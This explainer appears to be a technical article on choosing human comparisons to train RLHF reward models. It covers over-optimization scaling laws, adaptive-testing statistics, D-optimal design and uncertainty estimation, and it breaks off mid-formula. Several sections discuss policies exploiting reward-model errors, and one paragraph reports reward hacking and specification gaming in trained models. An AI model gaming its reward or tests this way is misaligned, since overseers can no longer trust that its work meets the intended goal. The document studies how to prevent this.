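# Choosing human comparisons that correct the reward errors an optimizer exploits

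## How comparisons train a reward model, and how optimization exploits its errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train an AI model when nobody can write down a formula for good behavior. People compare pairs of the model's outputs and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

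Human comparisons take time and money, so a project can collect only a limited number. The simplest approach is to pick pairs of outputs at random. Active preference learning is the study of how to use the answers so far to choose which two outputs a person should compare next. A good choice depends on how the reward model's scores will be used. They serve as a target for optimization, which favors outputs that the reward model scores too highly. A comparison that corrects one of those scores can be far more useful than one that refines a score the training never uses.

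### From a choice to a score

A comparison query is a pair of responses that a labeler ranks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on language models. Asked who the South African president is, Google's older model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The labeler preferred GPT-4's response. The record includes that choice, but not the reasons for it or how strong the preference was.

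The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, links such choices to numbers. It gives each response a reward r and sets the chance that a labeler prefers A to B, for a prompt x, at

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. This allows for labelers disagreeing or making mistakes, which they do more often when two responses are close in quality.

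To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the parameters to maximize the probability of the observed choices. They do this by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the dataset.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, so comparisons cannot reveal an absolute level of quality. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the prompt and response. Liu and colleagues count 4,096 such features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Comparing A with B gives information about the weights only along the difference between the two feature vectors, which is one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. If nobody has compared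 responses that differ along some direction, the data don't determine the weights in that direction. The reward model still scores responses that differ along it, and those scores can be wrong.

### The policy and its penalty

The model that developers train against these scores is the policy, written π(y | x): the probability it gives to response y for prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that already imitates human-written answers. The standard objective is to maximize

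E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. For each response the policy produces, take the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, then average. The coefficient τ sets the price of moving, and at the optimum a response's probability grows exponentially with its learned reward.

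Best-of-n sampling, a simpler way to optimize, draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The conventional formula for the resulting divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For a sense of scale, keeping the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and keeping the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

Developers add the penalty because r is an estimate. The estimate is tolerable near the reference policy, because labelers have usually compared many similar responses there, but it may not be farther away.

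### Over-optimization

Over-optimization is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring it takes many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher gold score, and kept a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized policies against the proxies, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

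As optimization went on, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score climbed, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. A little calculus puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). Halving β lets the policy travel twice as far and gain twice as much before quality turns down. The best-of-n formula held up well: Gao and colleagues chose it from results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

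They connect the two constants to different kinds of error. Noise in the scores that is independent of quality makes the true gain smaller than the proxy's gain but does not reverse it. They attribute the reversal mostly to β, and to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model scores length itself, and optimization pushes the policy to lengths at which longer answers are no longer better.

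Reward models of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, but all of them improved with more data beyond that point. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, while training for four passes over the same comparisons did no better than training for one. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance. It acted like stopping optimization early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

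The formula also predicts that the final score will be β · d · log k higher if developers split a distance d into k equal legs, collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model before each leg. The paper derives this gain rather than measuring it, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. The gold-model design also cannot capture cases in which human labelers choose against their own intent.

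Some later methods fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and they also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning to these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, a fraction p of the responses suits any given prompt, and developers hold M comparisons and a KL budget K. No policy can then beat the reference policy by more than

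s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller term sets the limit. They advise increasing the budget K in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes some of what the reward model learned from the comparisons and a larger one risks over-optimization.

The experiment used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold reward, while growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. When M increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rises by only about 40%.

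That law covers pairs fixed without knowledge of the rewards, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. Their theory is of limited use for studying it anyway, because it treats rewards as independent, so comparing some responses gives no information about the others. Real reward models generalize from one response to another, so a well-chosen comparison can also improve their estimates for responses that nobody compared.

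The US standards agency NIST notes that companies using reinforcement learning for software tasks have begun to encounter reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing the task as intended. They have described efforts to detect and prevent it during training and to reduce it in the models they release. The alignment assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task but not its intent), cheating and overreach. Coding tasks often use automatic tests as graders instead of reward models learned from comparisons, so this experience is more relevant to reward hacking in general than to human labeling.

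### Over-optimization as distribution shift

A reward model that predicts choices well at the start of training can fail later because optimization changes the responses, and therefore where the model has to extrapolate. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) call this error "decision-dependent" in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method leaves the comparisons unchanged and trains the policy to hedge against plausible errors in the reward. It reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, both standard algorithms.

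*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) works the idea out in detail. Labelers compare responses from the starting policy, so fitting the reward model finds the parameters that best predict choices among those responses. After some training, the policy produces different responses, and different parameters would best predict choices among them, but training continues with the old parameters.

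Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited data from the starting policy may not fix this. Such data would contain every possible response, because a language model gives each one some probability. But the reward model generally can't represent exactly the reward that people have in mind, so its fit is a compromise that favors the responses the starting policy produces often. Similarly, a straight line fitted to endless points from the left end of a curve matches the slope there but misses the right end. If the reward model could represent the true reward, unlimited data would be enough, but real datasets are finite and contain few of the responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

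The direct remedy is to sample pairs of responses from the current policy and ask people to compare them. Ackermann and colleagues consider this costly and slow, so they reweight the old comparisons instead. Each pair's weight is the probability of its two responses under the current policy divided by their probability under the starting policy, so pairs that have become more likely count for more. They retrain the reward model with these weights, resume policy training, and repeat the process.

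On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a gold model, was 62.9% with standard training and 73.6% after three such stages. On a chatbot task the gain was smaller, from 21.3% to 24.5%.

It is less clear how much of this comes from correcting the shift. To keep the weights from varying wildly, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair 1,000 times more likely under the current policy counts less than 1% more. In a separate single run, they kept the old reward model and changed only the penalty, measuring distance from the most recent policy instead of the original one. That change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement from the full method, which reached 71.7%. The argument that data from the starting policy may not be enough does not depend on these numbers,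 but the experiments are weaker evidence for reweighting than the overall gains suggest.

Reweighting is also limited to pairs that somebody has already compared. If none of these pairs exposes a flaw in the reward model, exposing it requires a new comparison.

### Why comparisons differ in worth

Suppose a team can collect one more comparison. The candidate pool is the set of queries it could ask, such as all pairs among the responses it has sampled for its prompts. A selection criterion scores each query, and the team sends the highest-scoring one to a labeler. This score is often called an acquisition function.

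Many criteria for choosing comparisons start from a posterior, which gives the probability of each possible reward function after the answers so far. Each new answer multiplies a reward function's probability by how likely the labeler was to give that answer if that function were correct, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large neural network, so practitioners approximate it, for instance by using the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models.

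Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove, unlike noise in the labelers' answers. A predicted 50% chance that a labeler prefers response A to response B can reflect either. If every plausible reward function rates the two responses as equal, the labeler's answer is random and gives no information about which function is right. If half the posterior puts A ahead by 3 and the other half puts B ahead by 3, the prediction is also 50%, but a single answer moves the odds between the two halves from even to about 20 to 1.

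Epistemic uncertainty alone still does not settle which query to ask. On a given prompt, the learned reward overstates the policy's true quality by

Σ π(y | x) · (r_learned(x, y) − r_true(x, y)),

summed over all responses y. Each error counts in proportion to the probability that the policy gives the response. Take two responses that the reward model overrates by 2 points each, with the posterior equally wide on both. If the trained policy produces one of them 40% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time, they add 0.8 and 0.002 to the total. A criterion that ranks queries by uncertainty alone would treat the two alike.

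Training also changes π, making overrated responses more likely and underrated ones less likely, so the errors that inflate the score acquire the most weight. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the damage occurs where the evaluator had little training data, and superficial marks of quality come to dominate the score there.

The policy's current probabilities are therefore only a rough guide to how useful a query is. An underrated response can matter even if the policy almost never produces it now, because the policy would move toward it once a comparison corrected its score. An error shared equally by all responses to a prompt is harmless, however large, because it doesn't change the differences between their scores. A query about two responses the policy will never produce can still help if the reward model's shared parameters carry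 the correction over to responses the policy will produce.

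## Choosing questions by expected information, from adaptive tests to response pairs

The usual criteria for choosing comparison queries come from the statistics behind adaptive testing, which long predates reward models. An exam that gives everyone the same questions wastes many of them on people who find them far too easy or far too hard. In a computerized adaptive test, software picks each question based on the examinee's answers so far, so it takes fewer questions to produce an equally precise score. The GRE and GMAT, two admissions tests for graduate study, have used this method.

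### How an adaptive test picks the next question

*Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an adaptive test as a loop. The software estimates the examinee's ability from the answers so far, asks the question in its bank that is most informative at that estimate, and uses the answer to update the estimate. It stops when it meets a set condition, such as a maximum number of questions or a target precision.

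Testers call a question an item. In the two-parameter model, a person of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is the sigmoid from the Bradley–Terry model, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability rises with ability. With a = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula for a contest between the person and the item.

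Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of an answer depends on the unknown quantity, relative to the noise in the answer:

I(θ) = (dP/dθ)² / (P(1 − P)).

The denominator is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer. The slope dP/dθ equals aP(1 − P), so the expression simplifies to

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

Information from separate items adds up, and one divided by the total approximates the variance of the ability estimate.

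The product P(1 − P) is largest at P = ½, where the item's difficulty equals the examinee's ability. The curve is steepest there, so a small difference in ability changes the chance of a correct answer the most. The answer is also noisiest there, but the squared slope grows faster than the noise as P approaches ½. If an examinee would get an item right 99% of the time, somewhat weaker or stronger people would nearly always get it right too, so a correct answer rules out almost nothing. A wrong answer would be informative, but it happens only 1% of the time.

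*Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models* (Chang and Ying, 2009) sets out the procedure for items with a = 1. Suppose an examinee gets an item of difficulty 0 right and one of difficulty 1 wrong. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. Here σ(θ) + σ(θ − 1) = 1, so θ = 0.5 and the next item has difficulty 0.5. A right answer moves the estimate to about 1.2 and a wrong one moves it to about −0.2, and the software looks for the next item at that level. No finite estimate exists until the examinee has given both a right and a wrong answer, so until then the software raises the difficulty after each right answer or lowers it after each wrong one.

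Chang and Ying prove that this estimate converges to the true ability, with a variance that approaches 4/n after n items. This corresponds to a standard error of 2/√n, or 0.2 after 100 items. Even someone who knew the ability in advance and matched every item to it could not achieve a lower variance with such items.

High discrimination helps only once the ability estimate is good, even though the information formula squares a. When difficulty matches ability, an item with a = 4 supplies 4 units of information and an item with a = 1 supplies 0.25. If the person's true ability is two units away from the difficulty, the first item supplies 0.005 and the second 0.105. Chang and Ying construct a test with ever-growing discrimination in which the estimate can get permanently stuck at the wrong ability. They advise using less discriminating items early and saving the more discriminating ones for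 later. Any criterion that computes information at a single current estimate can fail in the same way when that estimate is poor.

### From test items to response pairs

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights w, and let v be the difference between the feature vectors of two responses. A labeler prefers the first response with probability P = σ(w·v). The comparison adds the matrix

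P(1 − P) · v vᵀ

to the Fisher information about w. The outer product v vᵀ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢvⱼ. It replaces the a² of the test item, and the factor P(1 − P) is unchanged.

For a fixed feature difference, that factor is 0.25 when P = 0.5, 0.09 when P = 0.9, and 0.0099 when P = 0.99. One evenly balanced comparison therefore provides as much information as nearly three comparisons at P = 0.9, or about 25 at P = 0.99. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) illustrates this with chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player's strength.

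The 50% rule does not carry over unchanged, however, because v also affects P. Two copies of the same response give P = 0.5, but the labeler's choice between them gives no information because their feature difference is zero. Suppose a reward has one feature with a true weight of 1, and two responses differ by x in that feature. The information is x²P(1 − P), which is 0.20 at x = 1, 0.44 at x = 2.4 and 0.28 at x = 4. The maximum is near x = 2.4, where the labeler prefers the better response 92% of the time. With many features, a better option is a pair whose features differ a great deal but which the current weights score about equally, because it combines a large v with a P near one half.

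### D-optimal design

Ability is a single number, so the information about it is too, but the information about a reward with many weights is a matrix. A criterion has to reduce that matrix to a score, and D-optimal design uses the determinant. Let M be the sum of the information from all comparisons so far, plus a small prior term that keeps the determinant above zero. The inverse of M approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so a larger determinant means a smaller volume of plausible weights.

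When the team adds one comparison, the determinant grows by the factor

1 + P(1 − P) · vᵀM⁻¹v.

The quantity vᵀM⁻¹v is the approximate variance of the reward difference between the two responses, given the answers so far. The best next query is therefore the one with the largest product of this variance and the noise variance of the labeler's answer.

To see the trade-off with two features, suppose earlier comparisons have given 4 units of information about the first weight and 1 unit about the second, so the determinant is 4. A query that differs by 1 in the first feature only, with P = 0.5, raises the determinant to 4.25. A query that differs by 1 in the second feature only raises it to 4.36, even if the labeler's answer is 90% predictable. If the answer is 99% predictable, the second query raises the determinant only to 4.04, so the first query is more informative.

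Maximizing the determinant also reduces repetition within a batch. If we start with 1 unit of information about each weight, adding two balanced queries raises the determinant to 1.5 if both concern the same feature and to 1.5625 if they concern different features. A team that ranked queries one at a time and sent the top 50 to labelers would lose this advantage, because near-duplicates get nearly the same score.

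### Expected information gain

D-optimal design describes the uncertainty around a single estimate of the weights. Expected information gain uses the whole posterior. Its formula is

gain = H(P̄) − average of H(P), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Here P is the probability of preferring the first response under one possible reward function, and P̄ is the average of P over the posterior. The entropy H measures in bits how unpredictable the answer is, from 0 when it is certain to 1 when both answers are equally likely. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now. The second term, the average of H(P) over the same posterior, is the unpredictability that would remain if we knew the true reward, which is the labeler's own noise. The difference is the unpredictability due to not knowing the reward.

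This equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward itself, because an answer gives as much information about the reward as the reward gives about the answer. The equality saves a lot of computation, because we can measure uncertainty over two possible answers instead of over a reward that can have thousands of weights.

The two kinds of 50% prediction from the previous section have different gains. When every plausible reward function rates the responses as equal, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. When the posterior is split evenly between A ahead by 3 and B ahead by 3, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is 0.28 bits, so the gain is 0.72 bits. Entropy sampling, a simpler rule that picks the pair with a predicted probability closest to 50%, gives both queries the same score.

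When the posterior is close to a normal distribution, expected information gain and D-optimal design select nearly the same comparisons. The entropy of a normal distribution depends on the determinant of its covariance, and a comparison reduces that entropy by about half the logarithm of the factor given above. *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2013) lists D-optimality as the criterion for gain in Shannon information. The two criteria can select different comparisons when the posterior has several separate peaks, as in the example of A or B ahead by 3, because no single estimate of the weights represents that posterior well.

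### What does not carry over from testing

Test publishers calibrate each item before the exam by estimating its difficulty and discrimination, then keep those values fixed during the test. Sharpnack, Hao and colleagues (2024), who work on Duolingo's English test, say in *BanditCAT and AutoIRT* that calibration normally takes hundreds of responses per item. A response pair, by contrast, is usually new and rarely gets more than a few judgments. Its "item parameters" are features computed by the network that the comparisons are supposed to train, so an error in the features also distorts the choice of queries.

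Adaptive testing depends heavily on calibration. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, with AI models as the examinees and items calibrated on the recorded responses of other models. Adaptive selection cut the number of items by at least 80% on every benchmark where it could reproduce the full ranking of models with a correlation above 0.90. A fixed subset of well-chosen items, the same for every model, cut the number by 80% to 99.8%. Much of the benefit thus came from knowing which items were informative, and a team with a pool of new response pairs has no earlier record that would show this.

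When an adaptive test measures ability as a single number, software can track its posterior on a grid of possible values, but Sharpnack and colleagues note that this fails when a test measures several abilities at once. Such tests often use D-optimal selection. *Initial Development of a Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Test for Intensive Longitudinal Assessment*, a study of suicide risk, describes a test that covers 14 domains and starts each session with one item from each. Starting with one comparison per feature is impossible for a reward model with 4,096 features and a budget of a few thousand comparisons.

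Finally, the examinee's ability and the item bank do not change during a test, while a policy in training keeps producing new responses. Liu and colleagues also point out that design criteria for reward models often rely on local approximations, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are when the reward comes from a deep network.

### Fisher information in a reward model's last layer

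Shen and colleagues handle the nonlinearity of a deep network by applying the linear theory to its last layer. They treat the features that feed into that layer as fixed, compute the information matrix for the final weights, and use the model's own predictions for P. They retrain the model and compute new features after labelers answer each batch.

Choosing the best batch is hard because there are so many possible batches, so Shen and colleagues approximate it. They compute the determinant as if the batch contained the entire pool, measure how much it would change if a given pair had slightly less weight, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. This takes one pass over the pool instead of a search through combinations. However, the method can keep both of two near-duplicates, because they have almost the same effect.

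One study compared eight selection rules on two datasets, with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The rules included entropy sampling, a rule that picks the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap, and a batch version of expected information gain. D-optimal selection, with or without information from earlier batches, performed best overall and was the most stable across setups. One likely reason is that it needs only the last layer's features and one set of weights, while expected information gain needs a posterior, and approximating it poorly gives poor scores.

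Shen and colleagues also found that labeling became more efficient when they allowed comparisons across prompts, such as a response to a medical question against a response to a request for a poem. According to the linear theory, this is because responses to different prompts differ more in their features. But some of the extra information is about how answers to one prompt compare with answers to another, and a policy never has to choose between those.

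### Measuring where a decision turns

Some tests, such as licensing exams, only have to decide whether a person passes or fails, not give a precise score, so they can stop as soon as the result is clear. Thompson (2011) studied when to stop such tests in *Termination Criteria for Computerized Classification Testing*. One way is to stop when a confidence interval around the estimated ability no longer includes the pass mark. Another is to use a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the person's answers if their ability is slightly above the mark, divided by the probability if it is slightly below. With error rates of 2.5% on each side, the person passes when the ratio reaches 39 and fails when it drops to 0.026.

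In a simulation with 10,000 examinees, two versions of the likelihood ratio needed about 38 and 39 items on average, while confidence intervals needed 52 to 55. All classified about 95.7% of people correctly. A fixed test of the 50 items most informative at the pass mark classified about 93.5% correctly.

These figures compare stopping rules. Thompson also reports earlier research on which items suit each rule. Confidence intervals work best with items matched to the person's estimated ability, while likelihood ratios work best with items that are most informative at the pass mark, whoever is taking the test. Those items are too easy to measure a very able examinee's ability well, but they settle whether that person passes, which is all the examiner needs to know. Selecting items at the pass mark is the closest precedent in testing for choosing comparisons according to the decision they affect.

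Early work on preferences used a similar idea. Azari Soufiani and colleagues chose which person to ask next for a ranking of alternatives, to learn the group's overall ranking. D-optimality did not seem to suit this goal in their synthetic data. They proposed dividing the estimated difference between each pair of alternatives by its standard deviation, then choosing whom to ask so as to raise the smallest of these ratios. This directs labels toward the orderings that are still in doubt.

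Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, bring this approach to reward models. They assume a linear reward and a fixed pool of response pairs, and their goal is to predict the better response in every pair correctly. Each pair is like an examinee in a pass-or-fail test with the mark at zero: only the sign of the reward difference matters. Their simpler method scores a pair by

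D − |estimated reward difference|,

where D is half the width of the confidence interval for the difference. The score is the amount by which the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. Suppose one pair has an interval from 0.5 to 4.5 and another has an interval from −0.2 to 0.6. A rule that looks only at width would query the pair with the wide interval, although its sign is already clear. Its score here is −0.5, against 0.2 for the pair with the narrow interval.

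Zhao and Jun show how much this can matter with a pool of d pairs, each depending on its own weight. The reward difference is 1 for every pair but one, where it is a small ε. A rule based on width spreads its queries almost evenly and needs about d/ε² labels to determine the sign of every difference. With their score, queries to the easy pairs stop early, and about d + 1/ε² labels are enough. For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The gap is this large because only one pair is hard and labels for one pair give no information about the others.

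A second, more elaborate algorithm is guaranteed to predict every pair in the pool correctly with any chosen probability, such as 95%. Zhao and Jun bound the number of labels it needs. One term in the bound reflects how close the pairs are. Apart from logarithmic factors, this term is within a factor of about 3 of the minimum for any method if no true reward difference exceeds 3, and within a factor of about 19 if the limit is 5. The statistics behind the guarantee require queries that do not depend on earlier answers, so the algorithm ends by asking all its queries again and fitting the final model to the new answers alone.

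Zhao and Jun tested the simpler method on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They kept a 2-billion-parameter language model fixed, trained only a linear reward on top of it, and requested labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, their method predicted held-out choices more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal selection did well early but improved little later, while entropy sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun compare accuracy at equal label budgets and do not report the percentage of labels saved.

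They also used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. Their method scored higher than all five alternatives at three labeling budgets, though some of the confidence intervals included zero and its lead over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones. Picking the best of eight is light optimization, with a divergence of only 1.2 nats, so the test provides little evidence about errors that appear only under stronger optimization. Zhao and Jun leave open how their gains would affect a fully trained policy.

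The goal of getting every sign right has a more basic problem. If two responses' rewards differ by ε, it takes on the order of 1/ε² labels to tell which is better, yet a policy that picks the worse one loses only ε in reward. The method therefore uses the most labels on the pairs where a mistake matters least. Designers of pass-or-fail tests avoid this by capping the test's length and accepting either verdict within an indifference region around the pass mark, but Zhao and Jun's guarantee has no such region.

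### Rubrics as adaptive tests

Some reward training also uses item models directly, in tasks where an AI judge replaces the labeler. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion in a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good response, such as "mentions the main side effects". Judging every criterion for every response takes many judge calls. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats a response as an examinee, its quality as the ability, and each criterion as an item. A small network predicts a criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text and the prompt, and training updates the network with new verdicts. This is one way to address the calibration problem, because the network gives usable parameters for a criterion that no judge has applied before.

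For each prompt, the policy produces eight responses, and the software estimates their quality. For each unused criterion, it adds up the Fisher information the criterion would give about all eight responses. It sends the criterion with the highest total to the judge. The software then updates the estimates and repeats the process. Each response's estimated quality is its reward.

With half the criteria, adaptive selection reduced judge requests by 49.0% on medical and science tasks. That saving follows almost entirely from using half the criteria, but the experiment also found little loss of quality. Averaged over four datasets, the share of criteria the trained policy satisfied was within 0.1 percentage points of the 73.4% reached by a policy trained with standard GRPO and full judging. Because judging took more time than any other stage, each training step became 24% to 29% shorter.

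Most of this result comes from the new way of computing rewards, however. Yazdani and colleagues' method reached 74.6% with full judging. Its score fell by about 1.2 points when half the criteria were chosen adaptively and by 1.6 points when half were chosen at random, a difference of about 0.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run. A more direct comparison measures how many criteria the judge can skip before the training signal changes much. At a 95% correlation with the signal from full judging, adaptive selection skipped 21.0% of criteria and random selection skipped 10.0%. Choosing criteria once by their Fisher information, without updating after each verdict, skipped 19.3%, so most of the gain over random selection did not require adapting to the verdicts.

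An AI judge suits this method better than a human labeler does. It answers immediately, so the software can choose criteria one at a time, and it judges single responses instead of comparing two. The 49% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many human comparisons a project could save.

### Uncertainty that no policy would act on

Yazdani and colleagues measure responses that the current policy has just produced, so their information is at least about relevant cases. The D-optimal score and expected information gain, however, don't account for how often the policy produces a response, because neither formula contains the policy's probabilities π. The D-optimal score, P(1 − P) · vᵀM⁻¹v, depends on the predicted answer, the features of the two responses and the comparisons so far. Expected information gain depends on the posterior and the predicted answers.

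D-optimal selection may favor responses that a trained policy would almost never produce, such as strings of broken code, because unusual responses have features that earlier comparisons contain little information about.

Measuring information about the reward as a whole has the same limitation. The logarithm of the determinant is a sum with one term for each independent direction in the space of features. Doubling the information along any one of 4,096 directions adds the same amount to the sum, whether that direction separates responses the policy is choosing between or responses it will never give. Zhao and Jun's score uses pairs instead of directions, but it treats every unsettled pair in the pool alike.

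## Estimating what the reward model does not know

Both scores require an estimate of uncertainty, which a neural network does not provide by default. Training produces one setting of the weights and doesn't identify the others that would have fit the labelers' answers equally well. Practical methods approximate this range of settings, and they differ in how much compute they need and which errors they miss.

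### Disagreement in an ensemble

The most common method is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and look for pairs of responses on which their predictions differ. The models start from different random weights or train on different resamples of the data. They make similar predictions where the comparisons determine the answer, but elsewhere the way each one extrapolates depends on chance. Each model predicts the probability that a labeler prefers the first response, and the pair's score is the variance of those predictions. Predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.107. Three predictions of 0.5 have a variance of zero, so the method skips pairs that every model rates as equal.

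In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this rule to train simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between clips one or two seconds long. They trained three predictors, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and sent people the tenth with the highest variance across the predictors' outputs. In tests with simulated labelers, the rule did worse than random selection in some tasks. The paper does not name those tasks in its text and shows the results only as learning curves averaged over three or five runs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and suggested using the expected value of information instead.

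Later results are also mixed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement in all its robot experiments because disagreement reliably led to the best policies in an earlier comparison of sampling methods. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found that the size of the candidate pool matters. Six people each labeled 100 queries in a maze task. Choosing 15 queries by disagreement worked slightly worse than choosing 15 at random when the pool was one person's queries, but slightly better when it combined all 600. On the full dataset, where the pool was far larger, disagreement consistently outperformed random selection.

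In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used ensemble disagreement to select human comparisons of summaries and found no significant improvement over random selection. The ensemble's estimated uncertainty correlated only weakly with its actual error, which they consider the likely reason.

Ensembles are also expensive. Five members take five training runs, and every candidate pair has to pass through all five models.

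### Uncertainty from a single network

A Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It treats the fitted weights as the peak of the posterior, measures how quickly the fit to the data worsens as the weights move away from that peak, and approximates the posterior with a normal distribution of matching curvature. If the fit worsens quickly in a given direction, the data determine the weights well in that direction.

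When a Laplace approximation covers only the last layer, its curvature is the information matrix M from the previous section, so D-optimal selection already includes this approximation. With 4,096 features, M has about 17 million entries, far fewer than the model has weights. A matrix covering all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

The method saves work by treating the network's features as known. If the network computes the same features for a correct proof and a subtly wrong one, the difference between those features is zero. The estimated uncertainty about which proof is better is then also zero, even if labelers have never compared any proofs.

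An epistemic neural network takes a random number as an extra input, and each value gives a different prediction, so one network can replace many. A common design puts several small networks, called heads, on top of a large model whose weights stay frozen. The large model processes each response once, and only the heads run repeatedly. Ten heads with two hidden layers of 128 units, reading 4,096 features, have about 5.4 million weights in total, less than 0.1% of a 7-billion-parameter model. The heads can combine features in more complex ways than a linear last layer can, but neither can separate two responses with identical features.

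### Updating after every answer

Most of these methods retrain the model whenever new answers arrive. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, which avoids this. It adapts the extended Kalman filter, an algorithm for tracking a hidden quantity, such as a robot's position, from noisy sensor readings. Here the hidden quantity is the reward model's weights, and each answer from a labeler is a reading.

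The filter has to store how the uncertainty in each weight relates to the uncertainty in every other weight. Even a small network with several thousand weights would need a table of tens of millions of entries. Zhou and Biyik therefore train the network briefly on eight comparisons, saving 200 snapshots of its weights, and extract 200 directions that capture how the weights changed. From then on the weights can move only along those directions, which shrinks the table to 40,000 entries.

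After each answer, the filter corrects its estimate in proportion to its prediction error. For a single unknown weight, the update is

new estimate = old estimate + K(y − p), where K = Hs / (H²s + V).

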